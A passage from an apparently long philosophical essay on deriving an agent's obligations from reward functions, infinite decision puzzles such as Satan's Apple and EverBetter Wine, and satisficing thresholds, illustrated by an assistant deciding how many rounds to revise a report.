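2. Find all the optimal actions in the starting state by value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of how much reward each state can lead to.
3. For each optimal action, build a copy of the process in which the agent must begin with it.
4. Ask PRISM, an existing program for checking probabilistic systems, whether A holds in that copy. If it doesn't, change the answer to "false" and stop.

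The statement A can include time and probability, as in "the agent has at least a 60% chance of eventually reaching the goal". A lower limit like this must hold however the agent acts after its first step, so the method shows what the first step alone guarantees.

The test case was a small grid with a goal, a cliff and two walls. A chosen move succeeded 70% of the time, and otherwise the agent slipped in one of the other three directions. Even for this grid, a full list of the agent's obligations could have more than 100,000 entries, most of them trivial. One randomly chosen example concerned the chance of remaining in a walled-off square that the agent could never enter.

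Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added a search for obligations that a designer would find interesting. Four computer science graduate students scored obligations from 0 to 100, and a statistical model learned from their scores which ones to suggest next. In the final round, the suggested obligations averaged 66 and random ones averaged 13. On average, 95% of the obligations in each student's highest-scoring quarter were suggested ones. However, the study was small, and the students rated how interesting the obligations were, not whether they helped to find a fault. The grid also had no ethical content, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge.

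### What the checker returns when nothing is best

The method assumes that the agent has finitely many actions at each moment. If the assistant could instead choose any number of rounds in a single action, no action would be optimal, so the logic would make everything obligatory, as the best-worlds rule does. If step 2 of the algorithm produced an empty list, the program would keep its initial answer and return "true" for every obligation. In practice, the program would probably fail earlier, because value iteration would have to compare infinitely many actions.

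The supporting proofs also require that an optimal action exist. To prove that an agent can do whatever it ought to do, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point to an optimal action that fulfills the obligation. They then use this result to prove that an agent's obligations never conflict.

Splitting the decision into steps satisfies the assumption but doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant decides after each round whether to continue or hand over the report, it has only two actions at a time. But without discounting, continuing always allows it to earn more than handing over the report, so value iteration would rate continuing as the only optimal action after every round. The checker would output a duty to continue each time, and an assistant that fulfilled all of these duties would never hand over the report and would earn nothing.

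The trap arises from judging each step separately. *Strategic Oughts* (2001), a chapter of Horty's book, extends the account of "ought" to strategies, which specify an action for each moment. If we apply the three-part rule to whole strategies, never handing over the report is worth 0, and handing it over after two rounds is worth 0.5. Every strategy worth at least 0.5 includes handing over the report, so the assistant ought to hand it over eventually. But the assistant still has an unlimited series of duties about how long to wait.

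Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid the problem by discounting future rewards, which their calculation needs in order to converge. The discount factor then determines the number of rounds, but a factor chosen only to make the calculation converge is not evidence of what the judges wanted.

### Training an agent to meet an obligation

A designer may want to change an obligation derived from the agent's reward function. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) let the designer state an obligation separately and then train the agent to earn as much reward as possible while meeting it. Their example is a home-care robot that earns more reward for finishing its tasks quickly but must respect the order in which people expect to shower, eat and take their medication.

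Training starts with a policy that meets the obligation. At each state, the algorithm considers only actions that keep the probability of meeting the obligation high enough, and switches to a new action if this increases the expected reward. It stops when no switch at any single state would help. The result is a local optimum, so changing the actions at several states together may still give a better policy.

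In a test with four states, the algorithm found the same policy as an exhaustive search. In a grid with six states, a robot had to have at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard. The algorithm met this condition but returned an inferior policy. Random exploration helped, but even with the best setting, the algorithm found the optimal policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

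The proof that training ends also depends on there being finitely many policies. Each update improves the policy, so training never returns to an earlier one and must eventually stop. If the assistant could choose any number of rounds directly, replacing n with n + 1 would always be an improvement. The updates would never stop, and there would not even be a local optimum.

Scheutz and Little have an agent infer which actions are obligatory or permitted in a given state from expert demonstrations instead of a reward. Forcing the agent to take the obligatory actions leaves it with fewer possibilities to explore, but the agent depends on having demonstrations that cover the situations it will meet.

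### The objection that a reward is not a duty

Every method that derives duties from rewards faces the objection that a reward function expresses what someone prefers rather than what anyone ought to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a designer who confirms that a nurse robot ought to help a patient, then discovers that it also ought to sometimes speed away to the next patient. The second "duty" may exist only because the designer rewarded quick work, since nobody would blame the robot for going slowly.

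Duties also behave differently from rewards over time. If you ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and you don't go today, you ought to go tomorrow. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that obligations derived from values carry over like this if the agent has acted optimally so far. If it has not, the obligation can disappear, even though people often most need to know what they still owe after they have failed to do something. In a dissertation on reinforcement learning and norms, Neufeld complains more generally that attempts to build ethical agents largely ignore the complexities of normative reasoning.

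Makarova and Abbas suspect that the obligations they study cannot be expressed as rewards added up step by step, which researchers have shown to be true of some requirements about behaviour over time. A designer could still assign a value to each complete history, but would need a description of the obligation to decide which histories deserve a high value. The value therefore could not explain the obligation.

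Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reply that choosing a reward function already involves ethical and social values, and that deriving obligations makes those values explicit. On this view, "the robot ought to speed away" means that the robot must speed away to maximise its reward. A designer who finds that obligation unacceptable can change the reward function.

The reply succeeds for this modest sense of "ought". It doesn't show that the robot has a moral duty, or that anyone ought to maximise the reward. A derived obligation also doesn't predict what a trained agent will do. The checker computes obligations from the rewards and the model of the environment, but training can leave an agent with a suboptimal policy, as it did in the six-state grid.

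Making a choice explicit also requires showing who made it. If a developer caps revision at 50 rounds, the checker reports that the assistant ought to revise 50 times. This result doesn't distinguish the judges' preference for more revision from the developer's decision to stop at 50.

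## Choosing from an endless series of better options

An assistant that always adds another round of revision, because each round would make the report better, never hands it over. Philosophers have discussed this problem since the 1980s, mostly through stories about wine, charity and the Devil. They agree that something goes wrong in the stories but disagree about whether the agent could have chosen rationally.

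### Wine, charity and days in Hell

John Pollock published one of the simplest versions of this problem in 1983. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever". He asks when we should drink it (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). A mortal owner has to open the bottle before dying. But suppose the owner is immortal and the wine is worth 1 − 1/n on day n. Drinking it tomorrow is always better than drinking it today, so the owner keeps waiting and never drinks it.

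Each of the owner's comparisons is correct, but the owner wrongly assumes that leaving the bottle closed today means drinking it tomorrow. An owner who will reason the same way tomorrow won't drink it then either, so the choice today is between drinking the wine now and never drinking it.

Landesman (1995) raised the same difficulty about doing good in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* As Clark (2012) retells the puzzle in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, the world will last forever and a trust's money grows faster than famine and poverty. The founder could always help more people by spending the money later, but if the founder never spends it, it helps nobody. Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) gives figures for a similar case. A fund of $100 million earns 3% a year after inflation, and $100 buys one person a year free of symptoms. Spending everything now helps 1 million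 people, waiting a year helps 1.03 million, and waiting a little under fifty years helps 4 million.

Clark thinks the founder should end the trust once it is large enough to eliminate famine and poverty, since that was its purpose. The forum essay *The Philanthropist's Paradox* points out that this moment never comes if the cost of solving the world's problems grows faster than the fund. Its own answer relies on the eventual end of the universe, after which there would be nobody left to help. Both answers add a fact, about the purpose of the money or the time available, to the judgement that waiting helps more people.

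The owner of the wine only misses out on something good, but the man described in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) ends up worse off than if he had refused the first deal. He is in Purgatory and can spend a day in Hell and then two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As his day in Hell ends, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and repeats the offer every evening. Accepting n deals and then stopping would give him n days in Hell followed by 2n in Heaven, but he accepts every deal and so stays in Hell forever.

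He goes wrong by judging each deal as if it were the last. A deal's value depends on which later deals he accepts, and if he accepts them all, he never gets his days in Heaven. Pollock later made the related point in *Against Optimality* that an autonomous agent, such as a planetary rover, can't evaluate a plan by the plan's expected value alone, because it may interact with other plans the agent has already adopted.

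### Burning one rouble in ten

Barrett and Arntzenius, in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, describe an agent who makes the greatest possible profit on every transaction and ends up worse off than one who makes the least. In a retelling by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, a bank gives a man roubles numbered 1 to 10 at 12:00, on condition that he burns number 1. At 12:30 it gives him the next ten, and he must burn the lowest-numbered rouble he still has, which is number 2. The offers come faster and faster, so he receives infinitely many before 1:00.

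Each offer leaves him with nine more roubles, but at 1:00 he has none, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on for every rouble he received. If he had burned the highest-numbered rouble in each batch, he would have had just as many after every offer, but at 1:00 he would still have numbers 1 to 9, 11 to 19 and infinitely many others. So the gain at each step doesn't determine the final result. García Fronti (2008) argues in *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle* that keeping track of the items is essential to understanding the puzzle.

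A smaller profit on each offer can be better. Suppose the bank also offered a single rouble each time, with nothing to burn. Somebody who always took it would gain one rouble per offer instead of nine, but would have infinitely many at 1:00. Pulier and Machina tried to dissolve the original puzzle in 2000. *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) argues that they misunderstood both the puzzle and supertasks, which are infinite series of tasks completed in a finite time.

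### Satan's Apple

The man in Hell failed to think about later offers. Arntzenius and his colleagues devised Satan's Apple to show that an agent who does can still end up with a disastrous outcome.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any of them, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she is better off taking any given piece, whatever else she takes. If she takes only finitely many others, the extra piece gives her more apple and she can still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra piece. Since this argument applies to every piece, Eve takes them all and is expelled.

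Suppose Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Satan is right that adding piece 1 improves any combination without it, but it doesn't follow that she ought to choose a combination that includes it. Arntzenius and colleagues explain that this inference is valid when there are finitely many combinations. One of them must then be best, and it must include piece 1, because otherwise adding that piece would improve it. This proof doesn't apply to Eve, who has infinitely many combinations, none of which is best.

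The table shows how the puzzles differ in what the agent has after a finite number of steps and after all of them.

| Puzzle | After n steps | After every step |
|---|---|---|
| EverBetter Wine | better wine than the day before | no wine |
| Charitable trust | enough money to help more people than the year before | nobody helped |
| Days in Hell | n days in Hell, then 2n in Heaven | Hell forever |
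| Roubles | 9n roubles | no roubles |
| Satan's Apple | n pieces, and Eve stays | all the pieces, and Eve has to leave |

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this pattern a discontinuity at infinity. Each choice in a series seems justified, but the choice that the series approaches is worth much less than the earlier values would suggest. The bounded scoring in the revision example fits the pattern if revising forever scores 0.

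Step-by-step reasoning can fail even when a best plan exists. Arntzenius and his colleagues imagine Fred, who says "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" on infinitely many of them. Always saying "1" would win. But no single answer affects the result, so Fred is indifferent each time. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. They think Fred acted irrationally if he could have formed an intention at the start that would have made him more likely to win.

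### Is every choice wrong?

One response is that an agent without a best option cannot choose rationally. *How to think about satisficing* (Tucker, 2016) attributes this view to Roy Sorensen and illustrates it with a genie who will give you any degree of well-being you name. Whatever you name, you could have named more, so on Sorensen's view your choice is irrational. Landesman says people who want to do as much good as possible face a "frustrating dilemma" in such cases. Lewis's rule leads to a moral version of the dilemma, since it forbids every particular number of revision rounds.

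Under Lewis's rule, the assistant can fulfil each of its duties, though not all of them together. These duties conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can" (nobody has a duty to do the impossible) only if separate duties always combine into a single duty to fulfil them all.

Separate obligations seem not to combine into an obligation to fulfill them all in the case of Sen's Ashraf, who can't save both the city and the people. Clark gives a more everyday example. A parent promises to take a daughter to a party and a son to a film on different days, and then both events move to 3 o'clock on the same day. The parent can keep either promise but not both, and Clark considers both obligations genuine. Two promises are enough to create the parent's conflict, while the assistant's conflict arises only from the endless list.

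The defence works only if the duties are separate. Suppose the assistant had a single duty to choose an option that no other option beats. No number of rounds would fulfil that duty, so the principle rules it out. If every number of rounds is wrong, the principle also rules out a duty to avoid doing wrong. Someone who holds the dilemma view can therefore say that each choice violates some duty, but not that the assistant ought to have made a choice that violated none.

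Sorensen could reply that calling an agent irrational criticizes it without implying that it could have done better. We can call a poem bad even if the poet could not have written a good one. That seems fair, but it makes the criticism much less useful. The criticism applies equally to stopping after one round and after a million, so it doesn't help an assistant that has to stop somewhere decide when to stop.

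### Permissible although beaten

Arntzenius and his colleagues think that the question "What should I do?" has no single answer when no option is best. They imagine God offering to let you live for any finite time you choose. If the value of your life rises towards a ceiling as it gets longer, you can come very close to that ceiling by naming a large number of years. If the value rises in proportion to the years, even the vague advice to name a large number is unavailable unless somebody sets a threshold. Without one, we can only repeat the ordering: two years is better than one, three is better than two, and so on.

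Other philosophers think some of these choices are fully rational. Tucker lists Pollock, Schmidtz, Slote and Langtry as holding that you may choose some arbitrarily high degree of well-being from the genie. He distinguishes this from satisficing in his strict sense, which means being content with "good enough" for its own sake. A person who names a high number to the genie may still want as much well-being as possible, and accept less only because there is no largest amount. If the genie set a maximum of 1,000, someone who wants as much as possible would have to ask for 1,000, while a satisficer could still ask for 900.

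A similar debate concerns whether God could have created a best possible world. Kraay (2013), in *Can God Satisfice?*, finds that replies to several arguments for atheism share a strategy. Defenders of theism concede that God cannot or need not achieve the best outcome, but insist that God must and can achieve one that is good enough.

There is a strong case for allowing an agent to choose an option when every option has a better alternative. A better option would have been available whatever the agent did, so its availability can't by itself show that the agent chose badly. But the same defence applies to an assistant that stops after a single round. Anyone who wants to permit stopping after a million rounds but not after one has to draw a line somewhere, and the preference ordering doesn't determine where.

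### Binding oneself to a plan

Now suppose Eve considers the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes within an hour. If she can irrevocably commit at the start to taking only the first million pieces, she can stay in the Garden. But committing to one more piece would have been better, and the same is true of any finite number, so no plan is best. Binding herself therefore protects her from disaster but doesn't determine which plan she should choose. A cap on revision rounds works the same way.

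Without that ability, what Eve should do depends on how she expects each choice to affect later ones. If taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the others, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she ought to refuse. But if she is certain that her present choice won't affect later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take piece 1, then piece 2 and eventually all of them. Resolving to stop after a million doesn't help, because when she reaches the next piece she still does better by taking it.

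To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and his colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers, who sit in separate cubicles and each decide about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so the best advice is to take piece 37. Every other adviser reasons the same way, so Eve takes every piece and is expelled. An adviser who believed the others were similar might refuse a piece because refusing would be evidence that they would refuse too. Arntzenius and his colleagues reject this reasoning because they think a choice should depend only on what it causes. On their view, Eve and her advisers are perfectly rational, and she suffers only because she can't bind herself.

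The binding also has to be extremely reliable, because Eve has to go on refusing forever. James Dreier pointed out that even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece is enough to ruin her, if the chances are independent. With infinitely many pieces, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. The same tiny chance would help the owner of the EverBetter Wine, who needs to open the bottle only once. An owner who always means to wait, but has a one in ten million chance of opening the bottle each day, will eventually open it with probability 1, after an average of ten million days.

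Arntzenius and his colleagues hold that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves to a plan. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) shows that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

*Rational choice* gives a finite case in which wanting to be bound is a sign of irrationality. A guest at a party would most like to drink exactly one glass of wine but, when choosing between any two amounts, always takes the larger. The guest can refuse the first glass, or accept it and then be offered a second, which the guest will also take. The guest therefore ends up drinking either nothing or two glasses, and one who foresees this will accept if the host offers to impose a limit of one. *Rational choice* concludes that the guest's choices frustrate the guest's own aims. This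 account of irrationality doesn't carry over directly to Eve. Her choices seem open to the same criticism, since she would never have chosen to be expelled, but unlike the guest she has no favourite outcome to be held to.

Eve's sequence of choices might also be irrational even though no single choice is. Arntzenius and his colleagues reply that people make decisions one at a time, so a rule about whole sequences would give them no motive to choose differently at any point. This reply seems inadequate if the agent is a program, because a developer can choose a rule for the whole sequence before the first decision.

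### Why expected utility does not settle the choice

Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory. If we treat the scores in the revision example as utilities, the example shows why such value is a challenge.

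Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If this happens on toss k, the assistant revises the report 2^k times. This is a version of the St Petersburg game. Under the unbounded scoring, r(n) = n, the expected score is:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

The lottery has a higher expected score than any fixed number of rounds, so the theory seems to recommend it. But the coin always gives a finite number of rounds, and half the time it gives only 2. Whatever the number, tossing again has an infinite expected score, so an assistant that recalculates before it starts revising will keep tossing and never hand over a report.

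The theory also can't rank such lotteries. If the assistant doubled every number the coin gave, it would do better however the coin landed, but the expected score would still be infinite. Or suppose the assistant enters the lottery with a probability of one in a million and otherwise stops after a single round. Its expected score is a millionth of infinity plus almost 1, which is infinite, so expected utility ranks this as equal to entering the lottery for certain, even though it almost always produces a report with only one round of revision.

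We could break the first tie by preferring a lottery that does better however the coin lands. But then tripling the numbers would beat doubling them, quadrupling would beat tripling, and so on in another endless series.

Under the bounded scoring, r(n) = 1 − 1/n, the same lottery has an expected score of 1 − (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, which is the score for three rounds. The lottery therefore ranks below four rounds under this scoring, although it ranks above every fixed number of rounds under the other. The ordering alone doesn't determine which scoring is right. The bounded scoring has no best lottery either, since adding one round to every possible result raises the expected score.

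### Would a ceiling on utility help?

Some philosophers respond by requiring rational agents to have bounded utilities. Vann McGee's argument for a bound, which *Trust in Bayes* discusses, uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and his colleagues present a version in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands tails. Leaving aside the case where it never does, which has probability 0, the bets are as follows:

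- Bet 1 wins $3 if the first tails is on toss 1.
- Bet 2 loses $4 if it is on toss 1 and wins $9 if it is on toss 2.
- Bet 3 loses $10 if it is on toss 2 and wins $21 if it is on toss 3.

The series continues in the same way with ever larger stakes. For someone who values every dollar equally, the expected gains are $1.50, $0.25, $0.125 and so on. But anyone who accepts all the bets loses exactly $1, which is worse than accepting none. If the first tails is on toss 2, for example, bet 2 wins $9, bet 3 loses $10 and no money changes hands on the others. The expected gain from accepting only the first n bets is 2 − 1/2^n dollars, so accepting one more is always better.

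A ceiling on utility blocks this construction, which needs stakes whose utility grows without limit. If utilities also have a lowest value, no lottery can have an infinite expected utility. But Arntzenius and his colleagues think that requiring utilities to be bounded excludes reasonable people. They imagine Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it added enough years. His preferences seem coherent, but they require unbounded utilities.

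They also argue that infinity causes the trouble even when utilities are bounded. Imagine friends numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on in an endless line. Friend 1 gives friend 0 $1, friend 2 gives friend 1 $2, and so on. Friend 5 receives $6 and gives away $5, and every other friend also ends up $1 richer. This works even if nobody in the line values money without limit.

Bounded utilities don't guarantee a best option. Suppose Eve's first piece of apple is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, but she is expelled, which lowers her utility by 10, if she takes infinitely many. All her utilities then lie between −10 and 1. She can still improve any finite selection by adding a piece, and taking every piece leaves her with −9. But she loses little by stopping after enough pieces, because their total value is bounded. After the first ten, all the remaining pieces together are worth less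 than 0.001.

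## Satisficing: where to set "good enough" and why

When utility has a ceiling, Eve can stop after ten pieces of apple and lose almost nothing. This suggests that the assistant should revise the report until it is good enough, then hand it over. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice satisficing. Satisficing produces a report whenever some number of rounds is enough to meet the threshold. But somebody has to set the threshold and explain why an agent may stop there when it knows that another round would be better.

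### Simon's stopping rule and Slote's moderate seller

Simon proposed satisficing in the 1950s as an alternative to the economists' ideal agent, who identifies every possible outcome and works out its value and probability. As Kraay recounts, Simon thought that people lack the information and computing power to do this, but can roughly divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and take any satisfactory one. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson 2005) quotes a definition in which Simon adds that the chosen option is "not guaranteed to be either unique or in any sense the best". A satisficer may happen to choose the best option, but doesn't check whether it is the best.

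Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. A satisficer in a cafeteria walks along the counter and takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough. An optimiser keeps looking until the counter ends or time runs out, then takes the best meal. They might choose the same meal, but for different reasons.

The philosopher Michael Slote defended a bolder form of satisficing in the 1980s. He imagines a person selling a house who accepts a satisfactory offer at once, although waiting a few days for a higher one would involve no cost or risk. The seller wants no more than a good price, and isn't anxious or tired of trying to sell.

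The revision example is closer to Slote's case than to Simon's. The assistant knows that each round raises the score, so it has nothing to search for. Simon's reasons for satisficing would apply if the assistant drew drafts at random and couldn't tell whether a better one would turn up.

### When it is rational to settle for less

Schmidtz thinks ending a search early is rational when the agent has other things to do. Time spent looking for a house is time away from work and family, so a person who wants life as a whole to go as well as possible may take the first house that is good enough. One of his acquaintances listed the features he wanted and decided to buy the first house with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had exactly 85%, and he bought it. Schmidtz suspects that satisficing makes most sense when people know exactly what they want, and when the difference between a satisfactory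 option and the best one matters little, as with toothpaste.

Schmidtz thinks satisficing stops making sense once a better option is clearly available. Suppose two buyers offer $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time, and the seller would be satisfied with either but prefers the larger sum. The seller can't justify taking $200,000 on the grounds that it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too. Whatever makes the larger offer better is also a reason to choose it, a point Philip Pettit made in 1984. Schmidtz adds that Slote's seller seems sensible to us partly because waiting for a better offer is risky in real life, and we can't rid our intuitions of that risk just by stipulating that it doesn't exist.

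Tucker finds two assumptions in this argument. He accepts the first, that a better option always gives us some reason to choose it. He questions the second, that anyone with such a reason needs a competing consideration to choose differently, because some reasons might justify a choice without requiring it. A satisficer could then hold that we must take improvements until we are well off, and that we may take or leave any improvement after that. Tucker claims only that the critics have assumed the opposite without arguing for it, not that he has shown this view to be true.

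Tucker's reply leaves the house seller's case undecided, which seems fair. The revision example is harder for the critics because, by their principle, every choice in it is irrational. Schmidtz holds that a choice is rational only if the agent didn't recognise clearly better reasons for choosing something else, and an assistant that stops after n rounds of revision knows that n + 1 would be better.

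Schmidtz discusses this difficulty using the case of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. He suggests that the owner might resolve to drink it by the end of the year and then pick New Year's Eve. The owner can't justify choosing New Year's Eve over the following day, but can justify picking some day, because otherwise they would never drink the wine. In the same way, handing over some report is better than revising forever. This is a good argument for stopping, but it doesn't help decide where to stop. As with caps on revision, whatever range the agent picks from, a higher one would be better.

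### Four ways to fix the threshold

Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes two ways an outcome can be good enough. It can exceed an absolute level, or it can come reasonably close to the best the agent could achieve. A developer could also require a certain gain over a baseline, such as a report revised once, or let the assistant stop when the drawbacks of another round would outweigh its benefits. The table applies each method to both scorings.

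| Threshold | r(n) = 1 − 1/n | r(n) = n |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute level of 0.9 | 10 rounds or more | any number of rounds |
| Absolute level of 50 | no number qualifies | 50 rounds or more |
| Judges prefer it to one round at least 70% of the time | 7 rounds or more | 2 rounds or more |
| Judges prefer it to one round at least 75% of the time | no number qualifies | 3 rounds or more |
| Within 0.01 of the supremum | 100 rounds or more | undefined |
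| Stop when the next round adds less than its cost of 0.0001 | 100 rounds | never stop |

An absolute level is the simplest threshold, but training a reward model on comparisons doesn't determine one. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the model's predictions but would make every report pass a threshold of 50, so the developer has to tie the level to something outside the model. For example, judges could mark which reports they would accept as finished, and the developer could then check those reports' scores.

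A gain over a baseline avoids this problem, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Each gain also corresponds to a win rate under the Bradley–Terry formula, so a gain of 0.85 means that judges would choose the revised report over the baseline about 70% of the time. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. Under the bounded scoring, a report revised for seven rounds beats a one-round report 70% of the time, while no amount of revision beats a ten-round report more than 52.5% of the time. A developer who started from the ten-round report and still required a 70% win rate would be setting a requirement that no revision could meet.

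Closeness to the best is hard to define as a percentage, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, gives the example of counting an option as good enough if it is at least 90% as good as the best one. The bounded scoring has no best option, but we can use its supremum of 1 instead, and ten rounds then qualify. If we add 100 to every score, the supremum becomes 101 and a single round scores 100, which is 99% of the supremum, so it qualifies too.

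Under ε-optimality, a report is good enough if its score is within ε of the supremum. This happens when n ≥ 1/ε, so ε = 0.01 requires at least 100 rounds. Unlike the other methods, this threshold guarantees that the assistant could have gained no more than 0.01 by doing anything else. Under the unbounded scoring, the threshold is undefined for every ε because there is no finite supremum.

Tyson's general formula for satisficing allows any threshold up to the highest score on the menu, so that something always qualifies. If there is no highest score, the threshold has to be strictly below the supremum. Tyson also lets the threshold vary with the menu. In his example, four options have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The agent accepts any of the top three when all four are available, but only the best when the worst is missing. Tyson attributes this to people noticing fewer of their own preferences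 when a menu is more complicated.

The ε rule, by contrast, never lowers its standard when options are added, though it can raise it. With a cap of 50 rounds, the best score is 0.98 and 34 rounds are close enough to it. Without the cap, the assistant has to do 100 rounds.

### Counting the cost of another round

Under the bounded scoring, going from n rounds to n + 1 adds 1/(n(n + 1)) to the score. If we deduct 0.0001 points for the time and computing each round uses, the hundredth round is just worth doing because it adds 1/9,900, but the next isn't because it adds only 1/10,100. Under the unbounded scoring, every round adds a whole point, so the assistant never stops if the deduction per round is constant and below 1, and stops after a single round if it is constant and above 1. A deduction that rises with each round would give a more sensible answer. If it is n/100 points for the nth round,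 the hundredth round's deduction equals the point it adds, so 99 and 100 rounds tie for best.

Schmidtz would call this a subtle kind of optimising. A subtle optimiser multiplies the chance of finding something better by the gain it would bring, subtracts the loss from searching, and stops when the result is negative. Suppose the assistant is drawing drafts at random, a better draft would add 2 points, and each draw loses 0.05. If the chance of a better draft is 5%, another draw is worth 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 points, and the assistant should continue. If the chance is 2%, another draw is worth −0.01 points, and it should stop. A satisficer only needs to know the threshold, not the chance of a better draft or the loss from searching.

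Once costs are part of the score, there may be a best option and no need to settle for less. But working out the costs also takes effort. Schmidtz observes that we would have to look for the best moment to stop looking for toothpaste. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, follows this into an infinite regress, since deciding how carefully to decide takes effort, as does deciding how carefully to decide that. He uses a simple model of a firm to argue that optimising can be positively irrational. In practice, a developer would roughly estimate the cost of a round and not refine the estimate, which means satisficing about when to stop.

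### "Should" as the only way to be good enough

The linguist David Oshima builds a threshold into the meaning of "should". He starts from a problem that the best-worlds rule faces even without an endless series. Suppose Adam should visit his sick friend Bob. Visiting and cooking dinner would be better than just visiting, so Adam cooks in all the best worlds. The rule therefore implies that he should cook, though most people would call cooking optional.

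Oshima, in *On Supererogation*, proposes that something should happen when it is, or is part of, the only way to make the situation good enough. Suppose the situation can't be good enough unless Adam visits. Then he should visit. But if it would already be good enough if he visited without cooking, he has no duty to cook.

In the revision example, suppose a report is good enough if it scores at least 0.99 under the bounded scoring. It reaches that score exactly when it has had at least 100 rounds of revision, so the assistant should revise at least 100 times. It has no duty to revise at least 101 times, because 100 is enough. Under Lewis's rule such duties continue without end, but on Oshima's account they stop at 100 rounds, so the assistant can fulfil all of them by revising 100 times.

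The account can also distinguish "must" from "should" by giving "should" a higher threshold. A student must hand in one paper to pass a class but should hand in two to get a decent grade. Similarly, the assistant might have to revise 10 times to reach 0.9, but it should revise 100 times to reach 0.99.

Oshima lets the context determine the threshold, which is reasonable for a theory of what people mean, but a developer still has to provide that context. If the threshold were 1 or higher, nothing the assistant did could make the report good enough, and the assistant would have no duties.

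### Preventing good for no reason

Satisficing consequentialism is the moral view that an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough. It appeals to people who think a duty to do the most good possible would demand too much. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Bradley examines several versions and argues that each permits an agent to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one.

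Suppose a program is revising a report overnight and will hand it over after 1,000 rounds. The assistant cancels the program after 100 rounds, for no reason, and hands over the report as it stands. Canceling is permissible under both the bounded scoring with a threshold of 0.99 and the unbounded scoring with a threshold of 100, but it lowers the bounded score by 0.009 and the unbounded score by 900.

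*Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* explains why moving the threshold doesn't help. Suppose two people are trapped in a collapsing building. You can rescue neither, or you can lose both arms and rescue either one or both. Rescuing neither seems permissible, given the sacrifice involved, so it must be above the threshold. Rescuing one is better, so it must be above the threshold too. Yet it seems wrong to rescue only one when rescuing both would require no greater sacrifice. Wherever the threshold is set, it can't permit the worst option and forbid the middle one.

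*Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* therefore adds prerogatives, which can justify an act without making it better. In its example, the reasons for rescuing nobody, one person and two people have weights of 1, 5 and 10. Rescuing nobody also has a prerogative of weight 10, because people are entitled to keep their arms rather than sacrifice them in a rescue. An option rules out another if its reasons outweigh the other's reasons and prerogative combined. Rescuing two people (10) therefore rules out rescuing one (5) but not rescuing nobody (1 + 10 = 11).

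To apply this test to revision, suppose the assistant has a prerogative of 0.01 to stop after any round, perhaps because the client would like the report soon. Under the bounded scoring, the test rules out stopping after 99 rounds or fewer, because some longer revision scores over 0.01 more. It does not rule out any number from 100 upwards. This is the ε rule, now justified because ε measures how much improvement the assistant is entitled to forgo. Under the unbounded scoring, however, the test rules out every number of rounds, whatever the fixed size of the prerogative. If the prerogative is 10 points, for instance, the test rules out stopping at n because n + 11 rounds would score over 10 points more.

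Some satisficers have tried to answer Bradley by permitting a worse outcome only when the better one requires personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that these attempts fail. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers 2010) defends, with qualifications, a version designed to accommodate the intuitions behind Bradley's objections.

### When some shortfall is unavoidable

Bradley objects that the agent had no reason not to do what was best. If the assistant can choose any number of rounds, no number is best, so the objection doesn't apply exactly as stated.

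Unlike a strict satisficer, an agent that "submaximizes with motivation" in Tucker's sense wants as much good as it can get, but accepts less because of a countervailing consideration. A parent might favour their own family over a slightly larger benefit to strangers, or somebody might give up a benefit because getting it would violate a person's rights. Tucker counts the lack of a best option as another such consideration.

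This answers Bradley's objection only in part. The lack of a best option explains why the assistant has to stop somewhere, but not why it cancelled a program that would have stopped by itself after 1,000 rounds. An agent that wanted as much as possible would have left the program running. So Bradley's objection still applies to the cancellation, but not to an assistant that picks 1,000 rounds when it could have picked 2,000.

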